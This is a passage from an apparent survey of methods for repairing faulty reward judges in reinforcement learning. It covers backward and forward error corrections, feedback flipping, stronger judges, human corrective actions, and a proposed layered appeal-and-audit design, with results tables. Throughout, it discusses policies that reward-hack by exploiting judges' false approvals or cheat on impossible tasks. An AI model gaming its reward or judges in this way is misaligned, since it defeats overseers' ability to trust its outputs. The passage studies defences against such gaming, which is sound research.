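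This is probably one reason ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it, a finding from earlier work that Bukharin and colleagues cite. They also found that on ordinary answers, the disagreement between two reward models had almost no relation to quality (a correlation of −0.05), so a penalty for disagreement mostly adds noise. On answers from the attacking policy, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement is therefore more useful for finding bad outputs to label than as a permanent part of the reward.

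### Correcting for a known error rate

If a judge's errors are random, the designer can leave the judge alone and adjust how much its verdicts count. Let a again be the rate of false approvals, b the rate of false rejections and J = 1 − a − b. The *backward* correction replaces each reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

(r − a)/J.

On average, a right output earns 1 − b before the correction and (1 − b − a)/J = 1 after it, while a wrong output earns a before it and 0 after it. The corrector therefore gets the true reward on average.

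The correction makes individual rewards noisier. If a and b are both 0.45, J is 0.1, and an approval becomes 5.5 points while a rejection becomes −4.5. A single mistaken verdict then changes the reward by ten points, even though the true difference between a right and a wrong output is one point.

The *forward* correction avoids dividing by J and needs only b. It can do this by giving each approval a weight of b and each rejection a weight of b − 1. A right output then averages

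(1 − b)b + b(b − 1) = 0,

and a wrong one averages −J. Right outputs are still better than wrong ones by J, so training goes in the right direction. To estimate b during training, Cai and colleagues sent about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small language model for a second opinion.

Both corrections shift or rescale the scores, so they have to come after the step that subtracts the group's average score and divides by its spread, which would otherwise cancel them.

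Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test where a judge rejected answers in certain formats. With real checkers, Cai and colleagues' corrections scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a rule-based reward. El Mansouri and colleagues used labelled examples to estimate how often reward models were wrong, and then gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics with those models.

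The forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's labels, which repeated the model's own mistakes. Both corrections should fail on the faded scans too. With a and b both at 0.05, the backward correction turns every approval into 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06 points, so the corrector gets as much for each wrong change to a faded scan as for a right change. No one has tried either correction against an error that a policy can learn to trigger.

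Another option is to discard or reverse suspicious feedback. In *CANDERE-COACH*, Li, Das and Taylor (2024) first train a classifier on a small set of correct feedback from a teacher, who labels an agent's actions only "good" or "bad". They then compare new feedback with the classifier's predictions, keep for training the items that fit best, and reverse some of those that fit worst. Agents learned three simple tasks with up to 40% of the feedback wrong.

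The method assumes that errors are random and that the designer knows their rate. It also requires exactly two possible answers, so that reversing a wrong "bad" gives the correct "good". With ten classes, a label corrector could flag a label as suspect but couldn't identify the correct one.

### Using a more accurate judge

Replacing the judge with a more accurate one often helps less than its test accuracy suggests. Gupta and Joshi compare several replacements for rule-based checkers of mathematical answers:

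| Replacement | Gain in policy's score | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| Small model that reviews only rejected answers | 2.6 to 2.8 points | 6% per step |
| Rules first, then a model | 2.3 points | 25.7% |
| xVerify, a far more accurate checker | 0.8 points | not given |

The kind of error explains much of this. Rule-based checkers mostly make false rejections, which are less harmful than false approvals, so removing these errors brings only a modest gain. A model that reviews rejected answers can also approve wrong ones, and the study behind the first row doesn't report how often it did.

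Accuracy still matters when the judge is poor. In another experiment that the survey covers, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But a less accurate judge can sometimes train a better policy. Viswanathan and colleagues found that a judge working through a checklist trained better policies than specialised reward models that had scored higher on a standard test.

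A judge's effect can also depend on when it is used. Agrawal and colleagues' process reward model ruined a policy when it supplied the whole reward. When they used it only on questions where every attempt had failed an outside check of the final answer, reward hacking didn't appear. A policy that could already answer correctly then had nothing to gain from a higher process reward model score.

### Adding corrections to a faulty reward

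People can also correct the agent directly and leave the proxy reward unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) show short stretches of an agent's play to a teacher, who may pick a moment and name a better action. The agent is then trained to value that action above every alternative by a fixed margin, while also learning from the proxy reward. The teacher corrects at most 1% of the agent's steps.

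Most of the tests used trained agents as simulated teachers, and these were far from perfect. The table gives average scores in four Atari games. "Corrections only" shows the better of two methods that copy the teacher.

| Game | Proxy reward only | Corrections only | Both | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 2 | 25 | 62 | 66 |
| Seaquest | 707 | 790 | 1,275 | 1,072 |
| Hero | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 | 26,866 |
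| Alien | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 2,909 |

In Seaquest the agent did better than its teacher, so the proxy must have made up for some bad advice. In Alien the proxy added nothing. Jiang and colleagues also replaced some of the corrections with random actions. The agent performed well when fewer than a quarter were random, and clearly outperformed the teacher when half were.

Three small tests used real people, who gave fewer than 500 corrections in each. In Seaquest, the proxy reward did not properly credit rescuing divers. The agent that learned from people rescued an average of 3.2 divers per game, compared with 1.9 for the agent that learned from the simulated teacher. The human corrections therefore supplied part of the goal missing from the proxy.

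Jiang and colleagues suggest that the method works because the two signals are usually wrong in different situations, but they offer no theory of when that holds. A label corrector could use the method by training on both the judge's score and a few hundred corrections from people. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* supports this in general terms, arguing for repairing a hand-made proxy with human feedback because learning a whole reward from people is expensive. The corrections would not fix mistakes that the people making them share with the judge.

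### Layers of checks

No single judge has to be perfect if others can catch its mistakes, as appeals courts and auditors do. A training system could have similar layers of checks, starting with a way for the agent to appeal. An agent that faces an impossible task can earn reward only by cheating, so it should be able to report the problem, with evidence that another model can check. For example, a label corrector could report that a scan is unreadable instead of guessing what the judge will approve.

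After each task, a judge would look for exploits while the agent separately reported any it had used. A second, more powerful judge would compare the two reports. If the agent reported an exploit that the first judge had missed, the agent would earn reward for honesty and the first judge would be trained on the case. The first judge would also keep an archive of past exploits, so that an agent couldn't succeed with an old one.

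Each party would state how likely its report was to be upheld, and lose points according to the square of the error. If a report has a 70% chance of being upheld, a party that states 70% loses 0.21 points on average, and one that states 100% loses 0.30. A party therefore does worse by exaggerating, at least as long as the second judge is right.

The agent and the first judge may both be mistaken when they agree that nothing is wrong, so the system would also send a random sample of these cases to an expensive audit. The last judge is the weak point. A policy can get unlimited verdicts from the judges, but the judges have only a limited number of human labels to learn what people want. The whole system is still a design, with no experimental results.

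### Which errors each repair has faced

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable false approvals while a policy was training, each on one task or a few models. They found no method shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Two repairs described earlier, mixing in a perfect judge and buying targeted gold labels, add correct answers from outside, but their cost rises with the number of answers. The table covers the other repairs.

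| Repair | Errors in the tests | Result | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human queries on high-scoring images | False approvals the robot had found | 0% to 100% success with both repairs | Covers only what the robot reaches |
| Agent's own outputs as negatives | One exploit in a toy game | Behaviour repaired | Goal still not learned |
| Repeated retraining | Overoptimised reward models | Smaller decline over four rounds | Errors shared with the gold source |
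| Hardening against attacks | Strings and answers found by search | Fewer collapses, longer safe training | New searches, shared errors |
| Ensembles | Overoptimised reward models | Hacking delayed | Shared errors |
| Gradient corrections | Random and format errors | 1.2 to 6.7 points with real judges | Failed on the model's own mistakes |
| More accurate judges | Mostly false rejections | 0.8 to 2.8 points | New false approvals |
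| Corrective actions | Faulty game rewards, random bad advice | Usually better than either signal alone | Advice with the same errors as the proxy |
| Layered checks | None | None | Errors that every layer shares |
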